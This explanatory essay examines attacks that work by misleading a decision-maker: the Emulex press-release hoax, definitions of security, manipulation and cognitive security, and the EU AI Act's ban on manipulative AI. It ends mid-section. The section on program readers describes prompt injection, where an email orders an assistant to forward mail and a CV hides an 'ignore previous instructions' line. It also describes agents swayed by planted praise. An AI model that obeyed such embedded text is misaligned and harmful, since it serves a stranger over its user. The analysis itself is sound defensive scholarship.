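# Attacks that target decisions rather than data or systems

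## What the confidentiality, integrity and availability model protects

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the systems that hold it, against misuse. Practitioners usually define it by three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed it, and availability means that the right people can get it when they need it. Together they are called the security triad, or the CIA triad after their initials. Most everyday security measures, from passwords to backups, protect at least one of them. Some attacks instead cause harm through a decision. The attacker supplies something to read, and a person or program authorized to act reads it and makes the wrong choice.

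### The Emulex hoax

In a well-documented case from August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student in California, had bet against Emulex, a maker of data-storage networking equipment. He had sold 3,000 of its shares short at about $80 each, meaning he borrowed and sold them and would later have to buy replacements at the market price. The price rose past $113, and by 24 August he had a paper loss of more than $97,000.

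According to *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, Jakob used an alias and a college computer that evening to e-mail Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases to news organizations, and told it to issue an attached release in Emulex's name. The release, which he had written, falsely stated that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, and that the company would restate a profit as a loss. Jakob had worked at Internet Wire until the week before and knew what a genuine order looked like. The US attorney in Los Angeles, quoted in *FBI nabs Emulex suspect* (Richtmyer, 2000), said the e-mail used the language of Internet Wire's own procedures and claimed that its sales department had already reviewed the matter. Nobody telephoned Emulex to check, according to a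 business-school case study of the affair (Page, 2002).

Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning, as the market opened. The price fell by about nine dollars in roughly the first 40 minutes. At 10:13, Bloomberg News sent the story to trading desks around the world, and in the next 16 minutes 2.3 million shares traded and the price fell to $43. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false. Trading resumed later that day, and the shares closed at $105.75.

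In *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that the share price fell from $113 to $43 and that $2.54 billion in market value vanished, "only to reappear hours later". The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) gives a fall from $103.94 to $43 and a loss of $2.2 billion. The figures differ only in their starting point, which matches the previous evening's close in Schneier's account and the price just before the headline in the SEC's. Investors who had sold did not get their money back when the company's value recovered. The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16857* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million, and according to Schneier, the people who lost most had left preprogrammed orders to sell. Jakob, who had also bought 3,500 shares near the bottom, made about $241,000 and went to prison for 44 months.

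He did not break into any computer. He admitted two counts of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. Schneier nonetheless called the hoax a "devastating network attack" and classed it as a semantic attack, a term he took from Martin Libicki for attacks on the meaning that people give to content. There had been similar hoaxes before. In 1999 a fake news story about a takeover had raised PairGain Technologies' share price by more than 30%, and in March 2000 a forged earnings warning on a message board had lowered the share price of Lucent, a far larger company, by about 4%.

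The Internet Wire case is hard to classify under the confidentiality, integrity and availability model. Nobody read a secret, every server stayed up, and Internet Wire stored and sent the release as it had received it. But the sender was not who he claimed to be and the text was untrue, so one could argue that integrity failed. Whether it did depends largely on how integrity is defined.

### The standard wording

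The usual reference is ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of a family of international standards that organizations follow to set up and certify their security management. The final draft of the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), defines information security as the "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information". The US Congress wrote parallel definitions for federal agencies in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces them in its glossary.

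| Property | ISO/IEC wording | US federal law | A plain breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | information "is not made available or disclosed to unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes" | "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure" | A thief copies a hospital's patient records |
| Integrity | "property of accuracy and completeness" | "guarding against improper information modification or destruction"; this includes "nonrepudiation and authenticity" | A student gets into the school's database and raises a grade |
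| Availability | "property of being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity" | "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information" | An attacker floods a shop's website with traffic until customers cannot load it |

Authenticity here means that a message really comes from its stated source, and nonrepudiation means that the sender cannot later deny having sent it. The two columns are similar on confidentiality and availability but differ on integrity. The ISO phrase describes a state of the information, accuracy, and does not mention changes, while the statute is mainly about improper changes and adds authenticity. Internet Wire held an unaltered copy of an inaccurate text that did not come from its stated source, so whether that text had integrity depends on which reading of the term is used.

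The July 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 keeps 12 defined terms and drops 65, according to IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026). The 12 terms in the final draft include confidentiality, integrity, availability, risk and control. They do not include authorization, although the definitions of confidentiality and availability both depend on it.

### Authorization

Authorization is permission that a system's owner gives in advance for a person or program to do certain things with certain information. When someone asks to open a file or send a payment, a typical access control identifies them by a password or cryptographic key, checks what the owner allows them to do, and allows or refuses the request. Encryption similarly prevents anyone without the key from reading the information. A digital signature lets the recipient of a message verify which key signed it and that nobody has altered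 it since.

The confidentiality, integrity and availability model does not test whether an authorized request is a good idea. Suppose a clerk may pay suppliers up to $50,000. If a swindler sends her a convincing invoice and she pays it, the payment system will process the payment as it would one to a real supplier. Lowering the limit reduces the maximum loss. Requiring a second signature adds another authorized person, but that person will probably rely on the same invoice.

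The federal definition of security is protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction", where "unauthorized" applies to every item in the list. On the morning of the hoax, Internet Wire's staff were authorized to publish releases, Bloomberg's editors to run headlines, and investors to sell their own shares. Only Jakob's use of Emulex's name was unauthorized. He would have been exposed if Internet Wire had required a digital signature from Emulex, but that requirement would not have stopped a false release from someone inside Emulex who held the signing key.

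The statute defines a security "incident" as something that endangers one of the three properties without lawful authority, or that violates the law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. Under the second part of this definition, a fraud on a federal agency could count as an incident even if all three properties remained intact. It would count because someone broke a rule, regardless of how good or bad the resulting decision was.

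The philosophers Lundgren and Möller (2017) make a similar criticism in *Defining Information Security*. They treat the triad as the dominant definition of information security and give counterexamples to it. In one, they imagine a variant of Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, who has permission to open every file he gathers. Under the triad, security fails only when he hands the files to an outsider. If a traffic accident stops him on the way and his employer recovers the files, no breach has occurred, which seems wrong. In another, criminals take hostage the children of an administrator who controls an entire system. All three properties hold until the criminals make her do something to the information, even though they already control the system through her.

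Lundgren and Möller propose to replace permission with appropriateness. They define information as secure for a stakeholder if and only if every agent has exactly the access to each part of it that is appropriate relative to that stakeholder. This works well for the imagined Snowden, who had permission but should not have had it. It's less clear how the definition applies to a decision-maker who has been fooled. An editor at a press-release service should be able to publish releases, and she has exactly that access when she publishes a forgery. Arguably, Jakob was the one with inappropriate access, because he, like the hostage-takers, had gained indirect control of the wire through her. But he gained it by writing a letter that she believed, so someone could identify the fault only after judging that she should not have believed it.

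### How the choice of asset decides which attacks appear

Before choosing defenses, security engineers write a threat model, which names the asset they want to protect, the attacker, and the attacker's capability and goal. Some versions list the attacker's knowledge separately. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems classifies them by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge of the system. It sorts the objectives into availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises, which match the confidentiality, integrity and availability triad with privacy in place of confidentiality.

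The asset matters most, because an attack that does not affect it won't be listed as a threat. If Internet Wire's assets are its servers and its archive of releases, the attacker is an intruder who can probe the network and guess passwords, and who wants to deface the site or take it down. The company could have defended perfectly against that intruder and still have published Jakob's e-mail.

If the asset is instead the decision to publish, the attacker can be anyone with an e-mail account, the capability required is writing a plausible order, and inside knowledge of the company's procedures matters a lot. Internet Wire had safeguards against fraud, but according to the US attorney, Jakob got around them because he had worked there. The obvious defense is then for Internet Wire to call Emulex on a number that did not come from the e-mail.

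The asset could also be the investors' decisions to sell. Jakob never contacted any investors. He only needed to get a false statement into a channel they trusted, and Internet Wire was one of several. No measure at one press-release company protects those decisions, and the investors had no say in how any of these companies checked their sources.

A starker case comes from machine learning, where NIST describes attacks in which small changes to an image lead a vision system to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The system's code and stored data remain intact, so an engineer protecting only those would find nothing wrong, while one protecting the classification would see the attack. NIST classes these attacks as integrity violations, using "integrity" more broadly than the statute does.

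The standards do take deception into account. The ISO/IEC draft lists computer-assisted fraud among the threats, alongside theft, fire and flood, and it allows an organization to count the people and processes around its information as assets too. But the draft's three properties are properties of information. If an organization lists its staff's judgment as an asset, no fourth property defines what it would mean to keep that judgment safe.

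### When the reader is a program

So far the deceived readers have mostly been people, but a growing number are language models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. A user gives it a goal, such as clearing an inbox, and its developer connects it to tools such as an e-mail account, a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software executes the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. This repeats until the task is done. Much of what an agent reads this way is untrusted content, meaning material that it must read for the task but whose author may be hostile.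 Examples include e-mails from strangers, web pages and job applications.

In a prompt injection, someone places text in a model's input so that the model serves them instead of its user. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) describes an e-mail assistant that receives a message addressing it by role and ordering it to forward some of its owner's mail. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

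Older software has a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field on a website and the database runs it as if the site's programmers had written it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no such separation. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the developer's instructions and the stranger's CV reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

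He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a privileged program that an attacker can trick into doing what the attacker lacks the privileges to do. The term also fits Internet Wire in 2000 rather well. Jakob could not reach every major newsroom himself, so he had Internet Wire, which could, send his message.

In the recruiter example, the candidate was entitled to submit a CV, and the model had permission to read it. The recruiter's records stayed private, and the service ran all day. Nobody altered the CV after it arrived, or changed the job requirements or the other applications. All three properties therefore held, at least on the narrower reading of integrity, but the candidate still controlled the decision and got the interview by hiding a sentence in the CV.

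## What counts as an attack on a decision

The staff of Internet Wire and the recruiter's model both acted within their authority, and both made bad decisions because of something a stranger had written. Security writers have had names for attacks like these since the 1990s, but each writer defined the category differently.

### Semantic attacks and cognitive hacking

The oldest name for an attack on a decision is "semantic attack". *The history of the semantic hacking project* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) traces the term to Martin Libicki, an American analyst of information warfare, in 1994. *What Is Information Warfare?* (Libicki, 1995) describes attacks on civilian computer systems at three levels. Physical attacks damage the equipment. Syntactic attacks, such as viruses and break-ins, interfere with how it moves and processes bits. Semantic attacks affect the meaning of what computers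 receive from elsewhere. A system under semantic attack gives answers that do not match reality while its operators believe it is running correctly. The attack fails if they notice that something is wrong.

The targets in Libicki's examples of semantic attacks are machines. In one example, someone fools the seismic sensors at a nuclear power station so that it shuts down for an earthquake that isn't happening. In another, a medical server collects case histories from doctors and keeps recalculating which drugs work, and someone feeds it false histories that favor a useless drug. Few such servers existed in 1995, and Libicki put semantic attacks in the most speculative of his seven categories of information warfare. He expected that by the time the servers arrived, digital signatures would stop impostors and human overseers would catch data that looked wrong.

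Five years later, Schneier applied the idea to people instead of machines. He wrote that the first two waves of network attacks were physical and syntactic, and that the third would exploit people's tendency to believe what they read. One of his examples is a fake recipe by the magicians Penn and Teller that mixes baking soda with lemon juice and erupts all over the kitchen. Anyone could post it on a cooking website and wait for search engines to find it. He did not believe digital signatures would solve the problem, and in this example, signing the recipe would not stop the mixture from erupting.

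Schneier thought computers would be even easier to fool than people, because a program accepts a narrow range of input and can't look for corroboration. That is less true of an AI agent with a web browser. His category was also rather loose, since it included breaking into a newspaper's archive to rewrite old stories, which is ordinary tampering with stored data even if it later misleads readers.

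Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2002), at Dartmouth College, introduced a second term in *Cognitive Hacking*. Their longer treatment, *Cognitive Hacking* (2003), groups physical and syntactic attacks together as "autonomous" attacks, which work entirely inside computers and networks. A cognitive attack succeeds only if a human user changes their behavior. Emulex is their leading example too. They point out that such an attack may involve no unauthorized access, and that the traditional definition of computer security, essentially the security triad, covers it poorly. They say most security work deals with the time before anyone posts misinformation, and legal remedies come after someone has acted on it. They wanted tools for the interval between.

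Their boundary leaves out Libicki's power station, where no human needs to be fooled. It is also not entirely consistent. Their formal definition of cognitive hacking begins with "gaining access to, or breaking into" a computer information system, which Jakob never did. To include cases like his, they treat the whole Web as one system and count activities on it that violate the norms of communication or commerce, such as fraud and propaganda. They also count website defacement, which does involve a break-in but fools nobody, because visitors can see at once that something has happened.

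Some later writers narrowed the older term "semantic attack", and others widened it. Heartfield and Loukas (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and a Survey of Defence Mechanisms*, reserve it for deceiving a user in order to breach the security of a computer system, typically with phishing e-mails or fake virus warnings. They deliberately exclude swindles such as letters announcing a prize. Thompson and Guillory use the term much more widely, for attempts to manipulate decision-making by a person, a software agent or an organization. They say that the attacker needs to control only the conclusions that people draw from a system.

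### Five conditions

The wide version includes Internet Wire and the recruiter's model, but it is too vague to settle a doubtful case. A more exact definition can be built from conditions that someone can check separately. An attack on a decision is an attack in which:

- the attacker supplies something that the decision-maker may properly read for the task;
- access rules, stored data and services stay as the security policy requires, or the attack would have worked just as well if they had;
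- the decision-maker, who may be a person, an organization or a program, acts within their authority;
- the decision-maker chooses something other than what the relevant facts support;
- the harm comes about through that choice.

An attack on a decision uses material the decision-maker is permitted to read, which rules out the simplest defense of refusing that material. A recruiter, for example, can't refuse to open CVs. If a candidate instead broke into the recruiter's files and planted a glowing reference, access controls could have stopped them, and the case would be an ordinary intrusion.

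The condition on access, stored data and services omits the word "integrity" because the standard definitions differ on what it covers. Its last clause deals with mixed cases. For example, a swindler might break into a stranger's e-mail account and use it to send an invoice that the clerk would have paid from any address. The fraud then involves a breach but does not depend on it.

The authority requirement excludes the embezzler, who knows that he may not make the payment. It does not exclude the administrator in Lundgren and Möller's example, whose children are held hostage, but she still falls outside the definition because she has not misread anything. The threat to her children is real and is now one of the facts she has to weigh. Coercion changes those facts, whereas an attack on a decision changes only how a person understands them.

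"Relevant facts" means the facts that bear on the decision when it is made, judged by the criteria of whoever the decision is for, including facts the decision-maker didn't know. An investor who sold Emulex at $43 chose wrongly in this sense, even if selling was reasonable given the headline, so the definition doesn't imply that the victim was careless. If the candidate with the hidden sentence was the best applicant anyway, the attempt did no harm, however dishonest it was.

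An attack on a decision must cause harm through the choice itself. A web page that infects the computer of anyone who opens it does not qualify, even if false text lured people to it, because the infection causes the harm.

The word "attacker" in the list still needs explaining. A sincere adviser who gives bad advice can satisfy every condition, but it would be odd to say that he had attacked anyone. He differs from an attacker in the means he uses, and this difference is easier to state once the notion of a wrong choice is more precise.

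### Judgment integrity as an equation

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give a formal version of this idea for AI agents. An agent that obeys an order hidden in an e-mail has mistaken data for a command. But an agent can also go wrong without that mistake, because it has to read the data to decide and the data influences it. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives one a better score because the paper includes a claim that experts widely admire it. They call the missing property "judgment integrity".

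Let q be the user's query and d the untrusted content that the agent must read to answer it. J(q, d) is the agent's decision, which might be a score, a ranking or a yes or no. Let δ be something an attacker adds, and d ⊕ δ the content with the addition. The addition is task-irrelevant if it leaves unchanged the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Judgment integrity requires that for every task-irrelevant δ,

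J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy whichever of two printers will cost less over 5,000 pages. Printer A costs $120 and uses four cents of ink per page, for a total of $320. Printer B costs $180 and uses two cents per page, for a total of $280. The agent reads both product pages and picks B. The seller of A then adds a sentence to A's product page.

| What A's seller adds | True cost of A | True cost of B | Cheaper printer |
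|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $320 | $280 | B |
| "Experts consider this the best-value printer on the market" | $320 | $280 | B |
| "The box includes ink for 2,000 pages", which is true | $240 | $280 | A |
| The same sentence about ink, which is false | $320 | $280 | B |

The praise from experts changes neither a price nor an ink cost, so it is task-irrelevant. If the agent now buys A, the two sides of the equation differ and the user has lost $40. The true sentence about ink, by contrast, is relevant, and the agent should switch to A, which it would fail to do if it ignored everything sellers wrote.

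The false sentence about ink exposes an ambiguity. Qu and colleagues define irrelevance by the "ground-truth answer" of a correct reasoner, but do not say whether that reasoner knows the facts or only what is on the page. If the reasoner knows the facts, the false sentence is task-irrelevant and the agent must stick with B. But the page reads the same whether the sentence is true or false, so an agent that sees only the page must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one. On this reading, even an agent with good judgment cannot satisfy the equation unless it can check the claim elsewhere.

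If the reasoner knows only what is on the page, the lie counts as relevant, and an agent that believes the lie has kept its judgment integrity even though its user has been cheated. This is probably the fairer standard for testing how well an agent judges what it reads. But for deciding whether someone has attacked a decision, the standard has to take the facts into account, or a good enough lie would never count as an attack. The definition above therefore refers to facts, and it covers more than violations of the equation because an agent can reason perfectly and still be a victim.

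An agent can also satisfy the equation with bad judgment. One that always buys the first printer on the list satisfies it, because nothing added to a product page changes its choice. Another agent might wrongly choose A, then switch to B because B's seller added empty praise. It would violate the equation but end up with the right printer. Judgment integrity is a kind of stability, and it is useful only in an agent that is already reasonably accurate.

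The equation is hard to test because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same agent can give different answers to the same question, so a tester has to run both versions many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Testing also can't prove that the equation holds for every irrelevant addition, although a single failure is enough to disprove it.

### Who decides what the right answer is

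We can use arithmetic to work out which printer is cheaper, but there is no comparable method for deciding whether a scientific paper deserves publication, and competent referees often disagree. If nobody can say what the correct answer is, it seems nobody can say which additions leave it unchanged.

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that judgment integrity is "too vague to be useful". They agree that it is harder to formalize than rules about which tools an agent may call, but reply that naming it draws attention to a gap that existing defenses overlook. That is a good reason to want a definition, but it leaves open who decides what the correct answer is.

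The equation compares two decisions by the same agent, so applying it doesn't require knowing the correct decision. People only need to agree that the addition has no bearing on the merits. Two referees who disagree about a paper can still agree that a line of praise in invisible white text should make no difference to its score. A tester can have the agent review the paper with and without the line and compare the scores.

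This works less well when the addition is weak evidence. Suppose the authors truthfully mention that an earlier version of the paper won a prize. Some reviewers would take the prize as a sign of quality, while others would say a review should ignore reputation. They disagree about the criteria, and the natural person to settle that is whoever the decision is for. A journal can tell its reviewers to disregard prizes, and the recruiter had written down the job requirements. Qu and colleagues' informal wording is consistent with this, since it ties an agent's reasoning to its user's objectives.

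It matters that the criteria come first, because an organization that chose them after the event could call any argument it regretted accepting an attack. If nobody had set criteria, there may be no answer to whether an addition was irrelevant, and in that case nobody can show that there was an attack.

Assuming fixed criteria excludes attacks that change the criteria themselves. Thompson and Guillory argue that whoever defines the terms of a dispute often determines its outcome. Their example is whether an AI system is "sentient", where changing the definition changes the answer. A printer company could similarly persuade buyers that cost per page is the wrong thing to compare. The equation would miss this completely because it holds q constant. The five conditions could still apply, but only if the new criterion could be judged a mistake against some earlier or more basic aim, such as saving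 money.

### Hard cases

A true statement can be enough for an attack. "No customer has ever returned this printer" is true of a printer that went on sale yesterday. The statement has no bearing on cost, so an agent that buys the printer because of it has made a wrong choice and also violated judgment integrity. Thompson and Guillory go further, claiming that cognitive attacks succeed by steering how people understand data, not by hiding or falsifying it. That can't be true in general, because their own main example depended on a lie. In 1999, three people bought shares in NEI Webworld, a defunct company, for 5 to 17 cents each. They then posted more than 500 messages under various names claiming that another company was about to buy it. The price reached $15 within a day, and they made $364,000.

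Omissions are harder to classify. Say the seller of printer B leaves out that it needs a $60 replacement part after 3,000 pages. B then costs $340, and the agent should buy A. If the agent buys B, it has chosen against the relevant facts, and its user is worse off. The equation doesn't identify this as an attack, because the missing fact is relevant, and an agent that would have switched to A after reading it still satisfies the equation. The omission still counts as an attack on a decision if the seller supplied a product page and left the fact out to make the sale. Someone who supplies nothing has not attacked anyone, although the law may sometimes require them to disclose information.

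Suppose a regulator asks a company for its safety records, and the company sends 200,000 accurate documents to keep her from finding the one that matters. She has permission to read them all. A reader with unlimited time would reach the same conclusion with or without the padding, so strictly the padding is task-irrelevant. Under the equation, she therefore counts as having failed, which is harsh when she has a deadline. The five conditions give a more sensible result because they don't require the victim to be at fault. If she approves an unsafe product, the company has attacked her decision. If she never finishes reading, the harm doesn't come from a choice, and the padding is closer to an attack on availability, with her attention as the overloaded service.

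An attack with a forged sender can still count as an attack on a decision. The Emulex hoax meets all five conditions, since Internet Wire's staff were supposed to read such e-mails and Jakob did not need to break into anything to send one. The hoax may also be a failure of authenticity, but an incident can be both.

Whether a faked sensor reading counts as an attack on a decision depends on where the attacker interferes. Someone who shakes the ground next to Libicki's seismic sensor produces a real tremor, which the sensor records correctly. The power station's software then draws the wrong conclusion from an accurate measurement, much like the vision system that misreads a doctored stop sign. If the attacker instead changes the number on its way to the software, the shutdown depends on tampered data, so this is not an attack on a decision, even though the software makes the same mistake.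 A program that shuts the station down above a certain reading can be said to make a "decision", perhaps generously, because the station's owners have given it a choice that an operator would otherwise make, and it can choose wrongly. The classification is easier when a person reads the instrument. Heartfield and Loukas imagine an attacker showing a driver fake tire-pressure warnings on the dashboard, and a driver who pulls over in response has certainly made a decision.

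Credential phishing, the most common form of deception in computer security, does not count as an attack on a decision. An attacker sends an employee to a copy of her company's login page, she types in her password, and the attacker uses it to log in and copy files. She has been deceived, but the harm comes from the attacker's unauthorized access. Heartfield and Loukas call this kind of deception a semantic attack. A swindler who persuades a clerk to pay a false invoice does attack a decision, and he doesn't need to get into any system to do it.

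The clerk differs from the employee because her employer left it to her to judge which invoices were genuine, and she made that judgment. Companies generally give their staff no discretion about who may have a password. Perhaps both victims exceeded their authority, since the employee may type her password only into the real page and the clerk may pay only real suppliers. The distinction is sometimes hard to draw, so it helps to look at the steps one at a time. Heartfield and Loukas do this in their own classification, where they treat a fake e-mail, the website it leads to and the resulting infection as separate components. An attacker who steals a password to read the clerk's correspondence, and then uses what he learns to write a more convincing invoice, has committed an intrusion followed by an attack on a decision.

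### Persuasion and manipulation

An honest salesman can talk a customer into buying the wrong printer. She is entitled to listen to him, he breaks into nothing, and she is free to buy what she likes, yet she ends up $40 worse off. Cybenko and colleagues also had trouble telling an attack from ordinary persuasion, and conceded that it is difficult to draw a line between advertising and using misinformation to move a share price.

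Philosophers usually describe rational persuasion as giving someone reasons that they can examine and reject. Manipulation has proved harder to define. Robert Noggle describes it as moving a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from an ideal state. For example, a manipulator might cause a false belief, a desire for something the person has no reason to want, or fear when there is nothing to fear. On this account, the result of manipulation is always worse than what it replaced, but it seems possible to manipulate people for their own good by secretly arranging what they read so that they make a better choice.

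A rival account makes concealment the essential feature. The political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation as deceptive influence that causes someone to act against their presumed will. Other versions count an influence as manipulative if it is deliberately hidden from the person it works on, or if it defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on, even if it produces no false belief or bad result. The reasoning is that someone who knows that another person is trying to influence her can discount what she hears, but if she doesn't know, she will take the resulting choice to be entirely her own.

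Some manipulation seems to be open, however. Noggle mentions Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness, and the philosopher Anne Barnhill mentions blatant guilt trips. Defenders of the concealment account reply that a person who sees the pressure either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for a bad reason, which makes the choice her own. That seems too quick, since flattery can work well on people who recognize it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects instead that it's hard to say what must be hidden. Everyone knows why a cigarette packet carries a gruesome photograph, but few people know the psychology that makes it effective. The government presumably doesn't have to explain that psychology, as long as smokers know who is trying to influence them and roughly why.

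That answer suggests testing for an attack by considering whether the decision-maker would still have wanted the material to carry the weight it did if she had known who supplied it, why, and what they had left out. By this test, the salesman is not attacking his customer's decision, because she already knows that he wants to sell her a printer. The messages about NEI Webworld were an attack, because readers who knew that three shareholders had written all 500 of them would not have taken them for independent opinions. The company that sent the 200,000 documents was also carrying out an attack, although every page was accurate. Because the test depends on what the decision-maker would have wanted, not on whether the influence would still have worked, it can also count flattery as an attack when it works on someone who recognizes it.

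An attacker is someone who sets out to change a decision by means that fail this test. The honest salesman is not an attacker, and neither is an adviser who is sincerely mistaken.

Judgment integrity can therefore fail without an attack. Most scientific papers describe their own results as important, and human referees know to discount this. If such a remark raises an agent's scores, the agent has violated the equation, even though the paper is a normal one. An attacker could exploit this weakness.

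Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, contains a related test. It bans the sale or use of AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must do so in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

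Like the equation, the provision compares a decision with the one the person would have made without the influence. The standard is whether the person could make an informed decision, so no one has to say which decision was correct. This is an advantage when the choice is a matter of taste or political opinion. The drawback is that lawyers will have to argue about what "appreciably" and "materially" mean.

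The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) require distortion to go beyond "lawful persuasion" before the ban applies, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A system is likely to stay within lawful persuasion if it operates transparently, makes free and informed consent easier, and complies with applicable law. This is close to the concealment account, but awareness is not a complete defense. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban extends to subliminal techniques that people know about but cannot resist.

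Intention matters less here than in the definition of an attacker, because a distorting effect can be enough. Under a recital in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, however, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behavior when outside factors cause the distortion. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case needs its own assessment. There has been little opportunity to see how that works. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

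Article 5(1)(a) would not have applied to Jakob, who used no AI system. It also does not clearly protect the user of a shopping agent, because it covers distorting the behavior of "a person or a group of persons", and the user may never have read the seller's sentence that misled the agent.

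## What cognitive security means and how it is measured

The AI Act bans certain ways of interfering with a decision. Such a ban is one form of what researchers and defense organizations call "cognitive security", the protection of judgment and decision-making from manipulation. They disagree about whose judgment the term covers and what counts as manipulation.

The phrase also has an unrelated meaning. According to *What is Cognitive Security?*, the computer-security industry usually uses it for AI tools, modeled on human thinking, that detect security threats. A company could use such a tool to catch intruders and still be as vulnerable to a plausible e-mail as Internet Wire was.

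### Competing definitions

*Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive security for use in experiments. The definition is the degree to which people rely on "constructive, veridical information" over other information to make judgments and decisions that match the truth. "Veridical" means true, and "constructive" excludes true statements meant to mislead, a practice known as paltering. A person or a team can therefore be more or less secure.

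Allred and colleagues contrast their definition with a broader one by Ask and colleagues (2025), who describe cognitive security as having "trusted boundaries" that protect "cognitive assets" against "all forms of unauthorized influence or access". A cognitive asset can be a person's mental processes, a nervous system, an AI system or the way an organization makes decisions. The broader definition therefore covers both the recruiter's language model and the staff of Internet Wire, while Allred and colleagues' definition covers only the staff.

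In *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era*, Grahn and Taipalus reviewed earlier uses of "cognitive security" and defined it as a state and a process in which "undesired malign influence or manipulation" cannot alter human cognition. People are supposed to achieve it by combining knowledge and situational awareness with purposeful action. Taken literally, this is a very high standard, since a single successful lie would show that its victim was not secure.

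Armed forces more often write about cognitive warfare, which includes both attack and defense. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report by the alliance's chief scientist that does not represent its official position, gives several definitions, one of which describes the goal as "exploiting facets of cognition to disrupt, undermine, influence, or modify human decision-making". The targets can be soldiers, civilians or "artificial cognition", and the attacker may use any means, without necessarily knowing how behavior will change. The report describes only defensive research, but US officials also use the term for offense. The chief technology officer for AI at the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said a new program aimed to "disrupt the cognition and the thinking ability of an adversary".

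The EU's security research institute prefers the defensive term "cognitive security" to "cognitive warfare". Its paper *Smoke and Mirrors* (Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková, 2025) argues that "cognitive warfare" directs attention to the enemy's tactics, while "cognitive security" directs it to the weaknesses that make those tactics work.

Two cases illustrate how these definitions differ. In the first, a printer went on sale yesterday, and the seller truthfully says that no customer has ever returned it. In the second, a smoker asks a friend to frighten him into quitting, and the friend exaggerates the danger.

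| Definition | The true but misleading statement | The influence the smoker welcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and colleagues | A breach if the influence was unauthorized | No breach, if asking for it counts as authorizing it |
| Allred and colleagues | The buyer is less secure if she relies on it | He is less secure, because he now believes something false |
| Grahn and Taipalus | A breach if it is malign and changes her thinking | No breach, because he desired it |
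| NATO | Cognitive warfare only if an adversary is behind it | Not cognitive warfare, because no adversary is involved |

Allred and colleagues handle the printer case well, but their verdict on the smoker is less appealing because he got exactly the help he asked for. Letting a person's wishes decide the matter also causes problems, because the victim of a good swindler welcomes the swindler's advice. Grahn and Taipalus's definition works only if "undesired" means what the person would not want after learning the facts, which brings it close to the disclosure test for manipulation. The influence on the smoker easily passes that test because he arranged it himself.

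### Can influence be unauthorized?

The word "unauthorized" in Ask and colleagues' definition comes from access control, where an owner can decide in advance who may open a file. The word is hard to apply to influence because people don't decide in advance which sentences may change their minds. A reader has to understand a sentence before she can judge it, and by then it may already have affected her. If influence requires specific permission, every advertisement is a breach, but if opening a newspaper authorizes everything in it, the investors who read the false Emulex headline authorized its influence on them.

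The idea works better for organizations, which can write down what may influence a decision. Suppose a company lets clerks change a supplier's bank details only after a phone call to a number on file. If a clerk changes them because of an email, the email has had unauthorized influence in a fairly literal sense. A developer could similarly specify that an AI agent may take prices from a product page but not advice about what to buy, though the agent might not comply.

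No such rulebook exists for private individuals, so others have to judge which kinds of influence are illegitimate. Catena and colleagues recommend an existing Swedish model called DIDI, for deception, intention, disruption and interference. An analyst looks for hidden sources or purposes, an intent to harm, disruption out of proportion to any benefit, and covert operations to destabilize society. The analyst doesn't have to know what each reader agreed to, but still has to weigh harm against benefit. The last criterion also suits a foreign campaign much better than a dishonest printer seller.

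### The OODA loop and slow changes in trust

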